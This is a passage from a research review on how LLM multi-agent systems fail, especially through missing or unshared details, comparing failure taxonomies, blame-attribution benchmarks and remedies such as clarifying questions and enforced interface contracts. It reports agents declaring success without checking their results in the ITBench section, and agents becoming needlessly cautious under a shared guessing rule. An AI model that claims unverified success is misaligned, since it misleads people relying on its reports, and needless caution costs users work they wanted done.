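These percentages cannot show whether missing detail does more damage when agents share the work, because all 1,642 labelled traces come from multi-agent systems. The researchers would also have needed to label traces of single agents on the same tasks. They do compare the success rates of multi-agent systems with those of simpler ones, and find that the gains are often small.

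Most of the faults in MAST could also appear in a single agent's trace. A lone agent can disobey its instructions, repeat a step, keep working after it should have stopped, or guess when it should have asked. Only withholding information from another agent and ignoring its input require a second agent, and together they make up 2.75% of the labels. Including role disobedience, which usually means doing another agent's job, would add 1.5 percentage points.

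Even the category called inter-agent misalignment consists mainly of faults that a single agent can have. About 85% of it is mismatches between reasoning and action, derailing, and failing to ask for clarification. Some of these faults may still have arisen because several agents were involved, but the labels don't distinguish those cases. For example, an agent might derail because another agent misled it, or fail to ask because it assumed another agent already had.

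Matched traces would help only if the single agent had the same information as the team. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a formal result by Ao and colleagues showing that if two systems differ in their tools, retrieved context or transcript length, a difference in their performance cannot be attributed to how the agents work together. The same problem affected the main experiment in *The Specification Gap*, where part of the pair's disadvantage came from not seeing the constructor. In a matched version of the Berkeley study, researchers would give both the team and the single agent a complete specification, remove the same detail from each, and compare how much more often each kind of fault then appeared.

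## Other studies of recorded failures and reports from systems in use

The share of failures attributed to specification varies across other collections of failed runs. *AgentRx* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing failed runs, comes closest to a direct count with its category "under-specified intent". It reports the critical failure in each run, so its percentages are shares of runs, whereas MAST's are shares of labels.

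Under-specified intent was the critical failure in 33.3% of 39 failed runs in one domain, 19% of 42 in another, and none of the 44 and 45 failed runs in the other two. Overall, that is about 21 of 170 runs, or 12%, but this average would change with the mix of domains. The samples are small, and a true rate of up to about 8% could still produce no cases in 45 runs. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between a third and zero, so the share seems to depend heavily on the kind of task.

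### MAST's labels on newer models

Sebin and colleagues applied MAST's labels to 310 runs of ITBench, a benchmark that tests agents on IT work. The agent had to diagnose faults in online services, and it ran with three models newer than most of those in the MAST collection.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average recall (share of the correct answers found) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
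| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs in which the agent lost history | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Runs with a mismatch of reasoning and action | 31% | 92% (failed runs only) | 94% |

Sebin and colleagues describe Gemini's failures as isolated and those of GPT-OSS-120B as cascading. In a cascade, the agent's action doesn't match its reasoning, which leads it to depart from its instructions and eventually from the task. The number of failure modes doesn't prove that this happened, because a run with five unrelated faults has the same count as a run in which one fault caused four others. Gemini's failed runs also average more than two kinds of fault, so "isolated" describes them too favorably.

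The main faults varied by model. Gemini's main problem was incorrect verification: it often found the right signals but declared success without checking them. Kimi tended to stop too early or fail to recognize when to stop. Nearly all of Kimi's failures also included a mismatch between reasoning and action. But failed runs averaged 4.7 failure modes each, so a mode that appears in 92% of them makes up only about 20% of the labels (0.92 / 4.7).

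Some of MAST's most frequent failure modes did little harm here. Kimi repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs, probably because diagnosing a fault can require checking the same measurement several times. Agents also often disobeyed the task's formatting or ordering rules and still found the cause. These two modes account for 27.5% of the labels in the original MAST data, and both fall under its system design category.

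It is less clear which faults are fatal. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, but later list it among the faults from which an agent can recover. They also class a mismatch between reasoning and action as both fatal and recoverable. In an earlier version of the analysis, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) listed that mismatch as fatal.

The analysis doesn't report what share of failures came from missing detail. Sebin and colleagues say that failing to ask for clarification is a major cause of failure in smaller models, especially Granite and Llama, but they give no rate for it, and this experiment didn't include either of those models.

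The results are more informative about whether the design or the model is at fault. MAST classifies lost history as a system design failure, yet the frequency of lost history ranged from 0% to 24% when only the model changed. These traces come from one agent working with tools, so they also confirm that a fault in the "inter-agent misalignment" category does not require a divided task.

### Debates in which everyone has the same question

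For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, researchers ran 7,300 multi-agent attempts at tasks in finance, medicine, ethics, programming and other fields, mostly as debates. In a typical debate, agents answered separately, then saw each other's answers and reasoning and could revise their own for up to five rounds. The researchers based their categories on 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

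A language model summarized each debate and proposed labels, which the researchers grouped and refined. To test the labels, three people described the faults in each of 200 failed debates without seeing the categories, and 93.4% of the faults they described fitted one of the detailed labels. The table gives the share of failed debates in each broad category, and a debate can be in several.

| Category | What went wrong | Failed debates |
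|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The group did not correct an error or keep a correction | 94.9% |
| Consensus | The group settled on an answer badly, for example too early | 83.4% |
| Coordination | Roles, moderators or turn-taking caused or worsened the failure | 53.0% |
| Tools and evidence | Agents failed to find, use or share evidence | 44.5% |
| Reasoning | An agent misread the task or made a bad inference | 43.3% |
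| Communication | Agents did not exchange or challenge reasoning effectively | 14.2% |

The recovery figure is nearly true by definition, because a group that is still wrong after several rounds has failed to correct itself.

None of the labels covers a task description that leaves something out. The closest is poor information sharing, which appears in 29 failed debates (0.9%). Agents ignored or did not share a relevant piece of evidence in 300 debates (9.3%), and roles or access rights led to missing information or poor coordination in 393 (12.2%). Together, these groups cover at most 22.5% of failed debates. The share due to missing information must be lower, because the labels also cover evidence that agents had and ignored.

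Guessing was more common, with agents making an assertion without adequate evidence in 764 failed debates (23.8%). But in runs where agents saw only the question, the instructions encouraged guessing: "If unsure, still choose the best short answer span." The count therefore includes agents that followed instructions, and it provides little evidence of how often agents guess when they are free to ask.

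The tasks also partly explain the low share for missing information. Every agent in a debate works on the same benchmark question, which has a known answer, so few details are likely to be missing. The agents also don't build parts that have to fit together, so they face few shared choices. The researchers say their collection does not properly represent software development or agents that coordinate through files.

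By the published averages, groups in these debates ended up right only about a third of the time when most agents started with the same wrong answer, and lost the correct answer about 9% of the time when most started out right. Larger groups were more likely to override a correct minority, doing so in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% with seven. If agents share a bad guess about a missing detail, adding more of them may not help the one agent that guessed correctly.

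Agents' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. During the debates, it rose by an average of 10.5 points on a 100-point scale when the final answer was wrong and by 5.5 points when it was right. Average confidence at the end was 89 in debates that reached a wrong answer and 93 in those that reached a right one. An orchestrator that used stated confidence to decide which guesses to check would therefore miss many of the wrong ones.

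### Whether agents know what their partners need

To share a detail, an agent has to realize that its partner lacks it. *ToMAS* looks for failures of this kind in 242 MAST traces labelled as inter-agent misalignment, and tries to turn each trace into a question about what one agent should have understood about another. The correct answer to one question is that an agent in charge of a Spotify account needs an access token from its supervisor, not a password.

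Only 39 of the 242 traces (16%) produced a clear question. The authors had already excluded 258 maths conversations because the partner in them was a program that only ran code and so had no beliefs to misunderstand. Misalignment in MAST is therefore a much broader category than failing to understand what a partner knows, although some of the rejected traces may have included this failure among other problems.

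The study does not show how well current models would answer these questions. It tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which passed 2 of 28 questions and barely changed after attempted training. Scoring relied on overlapping words, so a correct answer in different words could fail. *ToMAS* cites earlier work in which models correctly answered over 80% of questions about a shared environment but under 40% of questions about a partner's knowledge. Those results are more relevant, but they come from simple games.

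### Assigning a failure to one agent and one step

The studies so far sort failures by type. Another approach, *failure attribution*, is to identify which agent caused a failure, and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this with 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

They define a *decisive error* as a pair (i, t) where agent i made a mistake at step t and the run would have succeeded if that action had been correct. In this hypothetical run, everything before step t stays the same and the later steps adjust to the correction. When several pairs qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

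Under this definition, a detail missing from the user's request cannot be the cause, because the request is not a step taken by one of the agents. In a simpler version of the earlier sales example, the only problem is that the planner guessed that the total should include tax. If the planner had written "excluding tax", the run would have succeeded. Its message is therefore the decisive error, even though it had no information about whether the accountant wanted tax included.

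Who&When also assigns the failure to the planner if the owner did ask for a total without tax and the planner left this out, because the planner is still the earliest agent whose correction would save the run. The benchmark therefore assigns details the owner never gave and details the planner left out to the same agent and step, although they need different remedies. If the planner passed the instruction on and the worker ignored it, the benchmark assigns the failure to the worker. Who&When also includes a written explanation of each failure, which could record whether a detail was absent or lost, but the scores for agent and step don't distinguish the two.

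It may still be fair to blame the planner for a missing detail if it could have asked the owner, but the pair (i, t) does not record whether the system allowed it to ask.

Later work has mostly kept this approach. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that several corrections could save a run but still targets the earliest one. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) requires the answer to be one of the agents' outputs, which also rules out the original request as an answer.

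### How accurately people and models assign blame

Attributing failures is difficult even for experts. Three annotators spent a total of 84 hours on the failures in Who&When and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their verdicts, which they settled by discussion.

The models were much worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. In the main tests with GPT-4o, the best average accuracy was 53.5% for the agent, when the model read the whole log at once, and 14.2% for the step, when it read the log one step at a time. When the model read the whole log at once, it found the right step less often than random guessing in some tests. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy for the step was close to zero.

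GPT-4o is now an old model, but part of the difficulty comes from the logs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the Who&When logs show what each agent wrote but not all the input it received. They judge that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures from such logs. This matters especially for underspecification, because only an agent's input shows whether it received a given detail.

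Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with full records of inputs, outputs and the system's setup. It covers two multi-agent systems and one coding agent. The table shows how accuracy changed with the information given to the model assigning blame.

| Information available | Correct agent or component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
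| Full record, and the model can rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

The full record helped most with finding the step, but the model still got the step wrong about two-thirds of the time. The human annotators' first, independent verdicts agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Like kappa, this measure corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

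Chen and colleagues also assign blame by a different rule. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to check facts misses the error, they blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until then. Who&When would blame the agent that invented the fact. Two studies could therefore read the same trace correctly and still report different shares for planning and verification.

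*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes that a failure has a single cause. Three experts separately reviewed 289 runs and marked every step that they thought contributed to failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and a single expert marked 56.1%.

In and colleagues argue that the experts had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. One expert might expect an agent to search the web before writing code, while another would accept either order. If so, the experts faced underspecification themselves, since the task specified what the answer should be but not how to find it. Some of the disagreement may simply reflect how strict each expert was. They had no shared view of a correct run, and a strict reader will mark more steps than a lenient one even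 if both agree about what happened.

They also claim that models are better at attribution than earlier tests suggested. They asked each model for several verdicts and scored how closely the combined ranking of steps matched the experts' votes. On runs from a hand-built system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. This is consistent with the low accuracy on Who&When, because the new score gives credit for ranking several plausible steps instead of requiring the model to find a single one.

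*Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (2025) tested whether models could identify the root causes of failures, which it divides into those in single agents, in the structure that connects them and in the platform they run on. Giving the models this list of causes raised their accuracy to only 27.4%. Adding the location of the failure raised it further, but according to the study, knowing where a failure appeared still leaves much of its cause unexplained.

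Attribution may be more useful for finding patterns across many runs. In Who&When, all three automated methods had poor accuracy on individual runs, but they correctly identified which agent in one system made the most decisive errors. Combining runs does not correct a consistent bias, however. If a method always attributes the failure to the first agent that acts on a vague request, it will miss the fault in the request in every run.

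### Which figures can be compared

The table sets out the category in each collection that comes closest to a missing or unshared detail.

| Collection | Closest category | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Labels |
| MAST | Withholding information | 0.85% | Labels |
| *AgentRx* | Under-specified intent | 12% on average; 0% to 33% by domain | Failed runs |
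| *Understanding Communication Failures* | Poor information sharing | 0.9% | Failed debates |
| ITBench analysis | Failing to ask for clarification | No rate given | – |
| Who&When and TraceElephant | None | – | – |

The 6.8% is a share of labels and the 12% is a share of runs, so they measure different quantities. In the debate study, 29 of about 15,100 labels (0.2%) were for poor information sharing, compared with 0.85% of labels for withholding information in MAST. Both studies rarely recorded one agent keeping a needed fact from another, but annotators may overlook such cases because an unsent message leaves less evidence than a wrong one.

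*Beyond the Leaderboard* sorts more than 60 kinds of failure from 27 papers into six groups. It cites the groups' resemblance to the categories in several of those papers, including MAST's, as evidence that its grouping is valid. But MAST's failure modes were among those it sorted, so some resemblance was inevitable. Only two of the 27 papers focus mainly on multi-agent coordination. Even if researchers independently arrived at the same categories, this would not show that each category causes the same share of failures.

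### Reports from systems in use

Benchmarks leave out many of the conditions in which people use agents, and public bug reports cover some of these. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares 1,196 failure records from GitHub with 397 from academic papers. The academic records mostly concern planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub records concentrate on task execution, including faults in tools, infrastructure and the connections between programs.

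The study warns that this contrast may reflect what people notice and report. A crash produces an error message that a user can copy into a bug report. A sales total that wrongly includes tax looks like any other total, and a user who spots the mistake may blame the wording of the request and try again. Suppose crashes ruin 100 runs and bad guesses ruin another 100, and users report 50 of the crashes but only 5 of the bad guesses. Bad guesses would then make up about 9% of the reports but half of the failures.

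Academic records have the opposite bias. Benchmarks come with known answers, so researchers can detect a wrong result even when nothing crashes. They also have reason to fix a broken tool or repeat an interrupted run before they study an agent's reasoning. Neither source shows how common each kind of failure is for ordinary users. The study also covers agent systems in general, not only multi-agent ones.

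Developers can often examine information about their own products that outside annotators lack, as the logs in Who&When show. Anthropic's 2025 report on its research system, discussed earlier, traces duplicated searches to the lead agent's short instructions. The company could read those instructions and see that they did not specify which subagent should cover what. The report is therefore good evidence that missing boundaries between subagents' tasks cause problems in a real product.

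Anthropic's account is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The company chose the example and did not say how many searches failed for this reason or for others. Companies are also more likely to describe problems they understood and fixed, and a vague instruction is one of the easier faults to explain and correct. Such an account cannot include faults that nobody noticed, and a wrong guess is especially likely to go unnoticed when it produces a plausible report.

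## Whether fuller specifications and clarifying questions reduce failures

If a missing detail causes a failure, supplying the detail should prevent it. Researchers can therefore use fixes to test the causes they suspect from labeling failed runs. But changing the agents' instructions may help for another reason, such as an extra check added at the same time.

### New instructions for ChatDev and AG2

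Cemri and colleagues tested two changes to ChatDev after seeing its chief product officer agent end discussions with the chief executive agent before resolving all the constraints. The first was a new set of role prompts that let only the senior agent end a conversation and told reviewers to look for edge cases specific to the task. The second was a new workflow that let work return to an earlier stage and ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had addressed every review, or after a maximum number of rounds.

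They made similar changes to AG2, in which a student agent and an assistant that can run Python code solve maths problems together. The new prompt had a clearer structure and a section on verifying the answer. The new arrangement had three agents: one reasoned without tools, one wrote code, and a verifier decided when to stop.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each version got right. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and GSM-Plus contains altered versions of school maths problems.

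| System and test | Original | New prompts | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4, GSM-Plus | 84.75 | 89.75 | 85.50 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, GSM-Plus | 84.25 | 89.00 | 88.83 |

ChatDev completed 8 of the 32 tasks originally, 11 with the new prompts and 13 with the new workflow. Even if those 13 included all of the original 8, the most favourable case for the new workflow, a sign test gives p = 0.06. On HumanEval, ChatDev solved about one more of the 164 problems with the new prompts and about three more with the new workflow.

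The AG2 results are firmer because Cemri and colleagues ran each version six times on 200 problems. The new prompt added about five points with both models. The new arrangement helped reliably only with GPT-4o. With GPT-4, it added less than a point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.4).

These gains are weak evidence that missing detail caused the failures, because both sets of new prompts also added more verification. Cemri and colleagues attribute ChatDev's 9.4-point gain to "improving agent role specifications alone", but the same prompts included instructions on what reviewers should check. An agent that checks its arithmetic will solve more maths problems even if nothing in its instructions was unclear. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would have to test the clearer roles and the extra checking separately.

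The new ChatDev prompts also did not fill gaps in the users' requests. One task asked only for a two-player chess game playable in the terminal. The prompts specified who could end a discussion about the game but did not specify which features it needed.

### The same information in five arrangements

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to change how agents were arranged without changing what information they had. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to forecast 100 prediction markets, in which people bet on whether an event will happen. Every arrangement had the same questions, tools and basic prompt, with web search disabled.

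They scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Tokens per market | Cost per market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three stages | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents, answers combined | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
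| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

The market prices scored 0.152, slightly better than any of the arrangements. No two arrangements differed significantly in paired t-tests, where the smallest p-value was 0.075. The agents could look up each market's price history, which may have moved all their forecasts closer to the market price and reduced the effect of the arrangement.

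A sample of 100 could also miss a moderate effect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take nearly 500 markets to confirm that discussion until agreement is worse than the other four arrangements. A clearer result is that the orchestrator used three times as many tokens as the independent agents and forecast no better. The experiment did not include a single-agent condition or vary how complete the instructions were, so it tests only an alternative to fuller specification.

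### A clearer request that did not help

The Wordle case is a more direct test because the user's request became more detailed. ChatDev still used a fixed word list after Cemri and colleagues had explicitly ruled one out.

But the new request left another choice open. It asked for a random five-letter word each day without a fixed word bank, so the program would have to get its words from somewhere else, such as an online dictionary. The part of the request that Cemri and colleagues quote doesn't name a source, and an agent that knew of no other source might well fall back on a list. The failure may therefore be due to this new choice, which arose once the user had settled the first, and not to a lost or disobeyed instruction.

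One program cannot show how often fuller requests fail. More detailed instructions did help in the simulated clinic, possibly because the agents there could act on them directly, whereas a request to ChatDev passes through several conversations, and may lose detail, before an agent writes the code.

### Questions at the handoff

A fuller specification can only fill gaps that someone foresaw, whereas agents can ask about a gap when it starts to matter. Telling agents to ask questions has a mixed record. ChatDev already encourages its agents to seek further details before they answer. In the system behind the failed phone logins, Cemri and colleagues had told the agent for each service to ask the supervisor for clarification when necessary. In that run, however, the supervisor lacked the username format, and the instruction did not cover questions from the supervisor to the service agents.

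Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, instead gave the job of asking to a separate small model that reads every message between agents. They first had annotators examine 824 execution logs and sort the errors in the messages into four kinds:

| Error | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | A wrong result or badly formed data passes to the next agent | 36.8% |
| Data gap | The message omits a detail, such as a unit or a condition | 29.1% |
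| Referential drift | Agents use the same name for different things, or different names for the same thing | 27.3% |
| Capability gap | The task goes to an agent unsuited to it | 6.8% |

More than half of these errors therefore involve missing or unclear information. These shares cover only errors found at handoffs, so they are not comparable with MAST's, which also include failures that occur while an agent works alone.

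The small model, not a fixed rule, decides when to ask a question. It reads the outgoing message and its immediate context, then either lets the message through or chooses an agent to ask and writes a short question. It learned by imitating a stronger model and then by trial and error. The training rewarded correct final answers and questions that needed no follow-up, and penalized repeated questions.

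Lin and colleagues added the model to four existing multi-agent systems, all running on GPT-4o mini, and tested them on five benchmarks of maths, general knowledge and programming. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. It rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points when GPT-5 asked the questions. The table shows the costs for one of the systems on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model asking the questions | Accuracy | Extra time | Extra cost |
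|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to ask | 94.9% | 8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.6% | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 29% | 34% |

The agents themselves used GPT-4o mini, so most of the gain on this benchmark did not require a stronger model. But some of the gain may come from having another model read each message. A question such as "Are you sure that 17 × 6 is 112?" corrects a mistake rather than filling in missing information. The main comparison did not include a version in which an extra model checked the messages without asking questions.

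Asking more questions sometimes made results worse. On a set of short programming problems, training without the penalty for repeated questions lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 81.3% and raised the extra time from 3% to 18%.

Lin and colleagues report that a single question resolved 82.5% of data gaps but only 58.3% of cases of referential drift. However, they counted an error as resolved if the small model did not ask another question, a behavior its training had rewarded. The resolved cases may therefore include some in which the answer was wrong.

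The standard benchmark problems usually contain everything needed to solve them, so a detail missing from a message was probably available elsewhere in the system. Another agent can often restore a detail that was lost, but not one that the user never gave. If the worker in the earlier shop sales example had asked the planner whether to include tax, the planner would probably have said yes, which would have made its guess look even more like an instruction.

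The system has to ask the user for such details. *MAC* (2025) compares several ways to do this, including letting only the manager agent ask before it assigns the work, and letting both the manager and the specialists ask. If the manager asks, every specialist can receive the same answer. The specialists may notice gaps that the manager would miss, but they may also interrupt the user more often. Whichever agent asks, the answers may recover only part of the lost performance, as the single-agent tests showed.

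### A shared rule for guessing

Agents built by different developers may be unable to ask each other questions. Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text that goes into every agent's prompt. It tells the agents how to choose when a detail is open, without settling any particular detail itself.

Under the handwritten version, an agent must avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that could be swapped for an equally good alternative. In the game with the cat and the dog, this rules out using a light to mean "cat", because the same light could just as well mean "dog". Agents given this text consistently removed the wall and took the guaranteed 5 points, including when the two players used different models.

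The effect in other games was mixed. The table gives four results for models playing with copies of themselves. A failure is a score at or below a level that Hayler and colleagues set for each game.

| Game | Model | Score without the text | Score with it | Failures without it | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of signalling | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 16% | 0% |
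| Tiny Hanabi (a small card game) | GPT-5.2 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 10% | 18% |
| Fragile bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 | −15.9 | 14% | 30% |

Failures became less common in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2, but the agents often became too cautious. In the signalling game, players can work out a code in the early rounds and then earn up to 10 points a round. With the text in their prompts, they took the safe 5 points every time. On the bridge, which collapses if both players stay on it, each agent sometimes waited for the other to go first. The average score still improved, because players lose 1,000 points in a collapse and very few by waiting.

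Hayler and colleagues also used a model to search for a better text by testing variations. The search selected a single sentence that was about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten version and worked better for Grok. It instructs agents to prefer actions that would still be reasonable if their partner interpreted the situation differently.

The handwritten rule did little for agents that wrote a program to play the game instead of choosing each move. The rule also works only when there is a safe option to choose, and a programmer deciding between a list and a dictionary may not have one. The closest equivalents are to write code that works with either, or to access the data only through a function that hides how it is stored.

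### Contracts that software enforces

An *interface contract* settles a shared choice by recording what one part of a program provides to the others. Writing a choice down is not always enough, since agents in CooperBench often ignored plans that their partners had clearly explained. *AECP* (Xue, Wang et al., 2026) therefore assigns some coordination to the harness that runs the agents.

Suppose one agent owns the code that stores job advertisements and another owns the search page. The first agent declares a contract for a function that returns the advertisements as a dictionary. The harness creates a placeholder for this function, so the second agent can start writing code that uses it. When the first agent submits its work, the harness compares the code with the contract and rejects any mismatch it can prove. The agent can then correct the code or revise the contract. If it revises the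 contract, agents that depend on the function cannot finish until they have read the new version.

Agents share discoveries through the harness too. If one learns that a function returns nothing for an unknown user, it attaches a note to the function, and the harness shows the note to any agent that later opens that code. The agents cannot send each other ordinary messages.

Xue and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks in which agents build a complete Python project from a written description. On average, it raised the test pass rate by 28.2% over a team that exchanged ordinary messages, and took 16.5% less time. It raised the pass rate by 8.5% over a team whose members worked in isolation while a manager merged the results.

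The comparison with the messaging team is well controlled, because both teams had three workers, the same plan, the same division of work and a shared workspace. It is therefore better evidence than the ChatDev experiment that poor coordination between agents was a cause of failure. However, it does not separate the effect of contracts from that of shared findings. It also does not show what happens when the user's request is incomplete, because every team received the same project description.

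The check is also limited because it examines the code without running it. It can detect a missing function, the wrong inputs or, in some cases, a list where the contract promises a dictionary, but it cannot detect that the dictionary wrongly includes expired advertisements. Although the harness makes an agent read a revised contract, the agent still has to adapt its own code.

The timing of checks and updates also matters. Chacón Sartori's detector compared the two halves of a class only after both agents had finished. According to Xue and colleagues, *Contract-Coding* merges changes to its shared document only after all the agents in a group have finished, so a worker may receive a change too late to use it.

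*Contract-Coding* is meant for requests that come without a specification, so much of the contract may rest on guesses about what the user wants.

### When more detail does not help

Remedies differ in how strictly they enforce a requirement. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels. A *prompt-only* constraint is included in the prompt, but the program never checks that the model followed it, as with the rules in ChatDev's role prompts. A *code-checked* constraint is tested by the program, as contracts are in AECP's harness. A *capability-bound* constraint is one the model has no means of breaking. For example, AECP's agents can't break its ban on ordinary messages because they have no tool for sending them.

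Stronger enforcement prevents disobedience, but it makes a wrong specification more harmful. If the planner in the sales example had turned its guess about tax into a rule checked by code, the check would have rejected correct work from a worker that left tax out. The automatic checker tested by Chen and colleagues was limited by the same problem because it relied on an agent's list of requirements.

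Giving every agent the user's original request is a simple protection against this kind of error, because each agent can compare its instructions with the source. For short requests, this adds a modest number of tokens, such as 20,000 if ten subagents each read a 2,000-token request once. But agents can still interpret the same text differently, especially when it contains many constraints, as the tests in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* showed.

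Adding instructions can also make an agent less likely to follow each one. Suppose an agent follows each of 20 instructions 98% of the time, independently, and would guess one unstated detail correctly 95% of the time. It gets everything right in 63.4% of runs. If stating the detail lowers its compliance with every instruction, including the new one, to 97.8%, the success rate falls to 62.7%. But if the agent would have guessed the detail correctly only half the time, stating it raises the success rate from 33% to 63%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a brief should focus on details agents are likely to get wrong.

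| Remedy | What it can settle | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller instructions | Details that somebody foresees | Time to write them, tokens to read them | Agents overlook or disobey them |
| Original request for every agent | Details lost between agents | Tokens for each agent | The request is incomplete, or agents read it differently |
| Question to another agent | Details that the other agent knows | An extra message and a delay | The other agent is also guessing |
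| Question to the user | Details that only the user knows | An interruption | Nobody notices the gap, or the user doesn't know |
| Shared rule for guessing | How to choose, but not what the user wants | Lower scores when a bolder choice would work | There is no safe option |
| Enforced contract | Interfaces between parts | Special software and some rejected work | The contract is wrong, or the fault lies in behaviour it doesn't cover |

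### Using one agent instead

A single agent avoids most of the choices that multiple agents would have to agree on, but it still has to guess at anything the user left out. Chacón Sartori's merging agent could have rewritten the whole class itself, which shows why using a single agent is appealing.

The results from Xue and colleagues suggest that dividing the work is worthwhile only with good coordination. Their method raised the pass rate by 28.2% over the messaging team but by only 10.6% over a single agent, so the messaging team must have done worse than the single agent on average. The benchmarks included sizable programs, with the reference projects in one of the three averaging 3,528 lines of code in about 27 files.

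In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the multi-agent teams did better than a single model even before any agent asked a clarifying question. A single GPT-4o mini model averaged about 76% across the five benchmarks, while the four multi-agent systems averaged between 78% and 80%. But the teams could make more calls to the model, so some of their advantage may come from extra computation. The benchmark questions were also short, so the agents had few separate parts to fit together.

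A compromise is to have one agent make the main shared choices before it divides the work. Xue and colleagues started all the teams they tested this way, with a plan that listed each module's responsibilities, public names and dependencies on other modules. Even so, they estimate that on one benchmark the messaging team used 22.2% of its tokens redoing work because of incompatible decisions where modules met. It used another 26.8% exploring what an agent had already explored.
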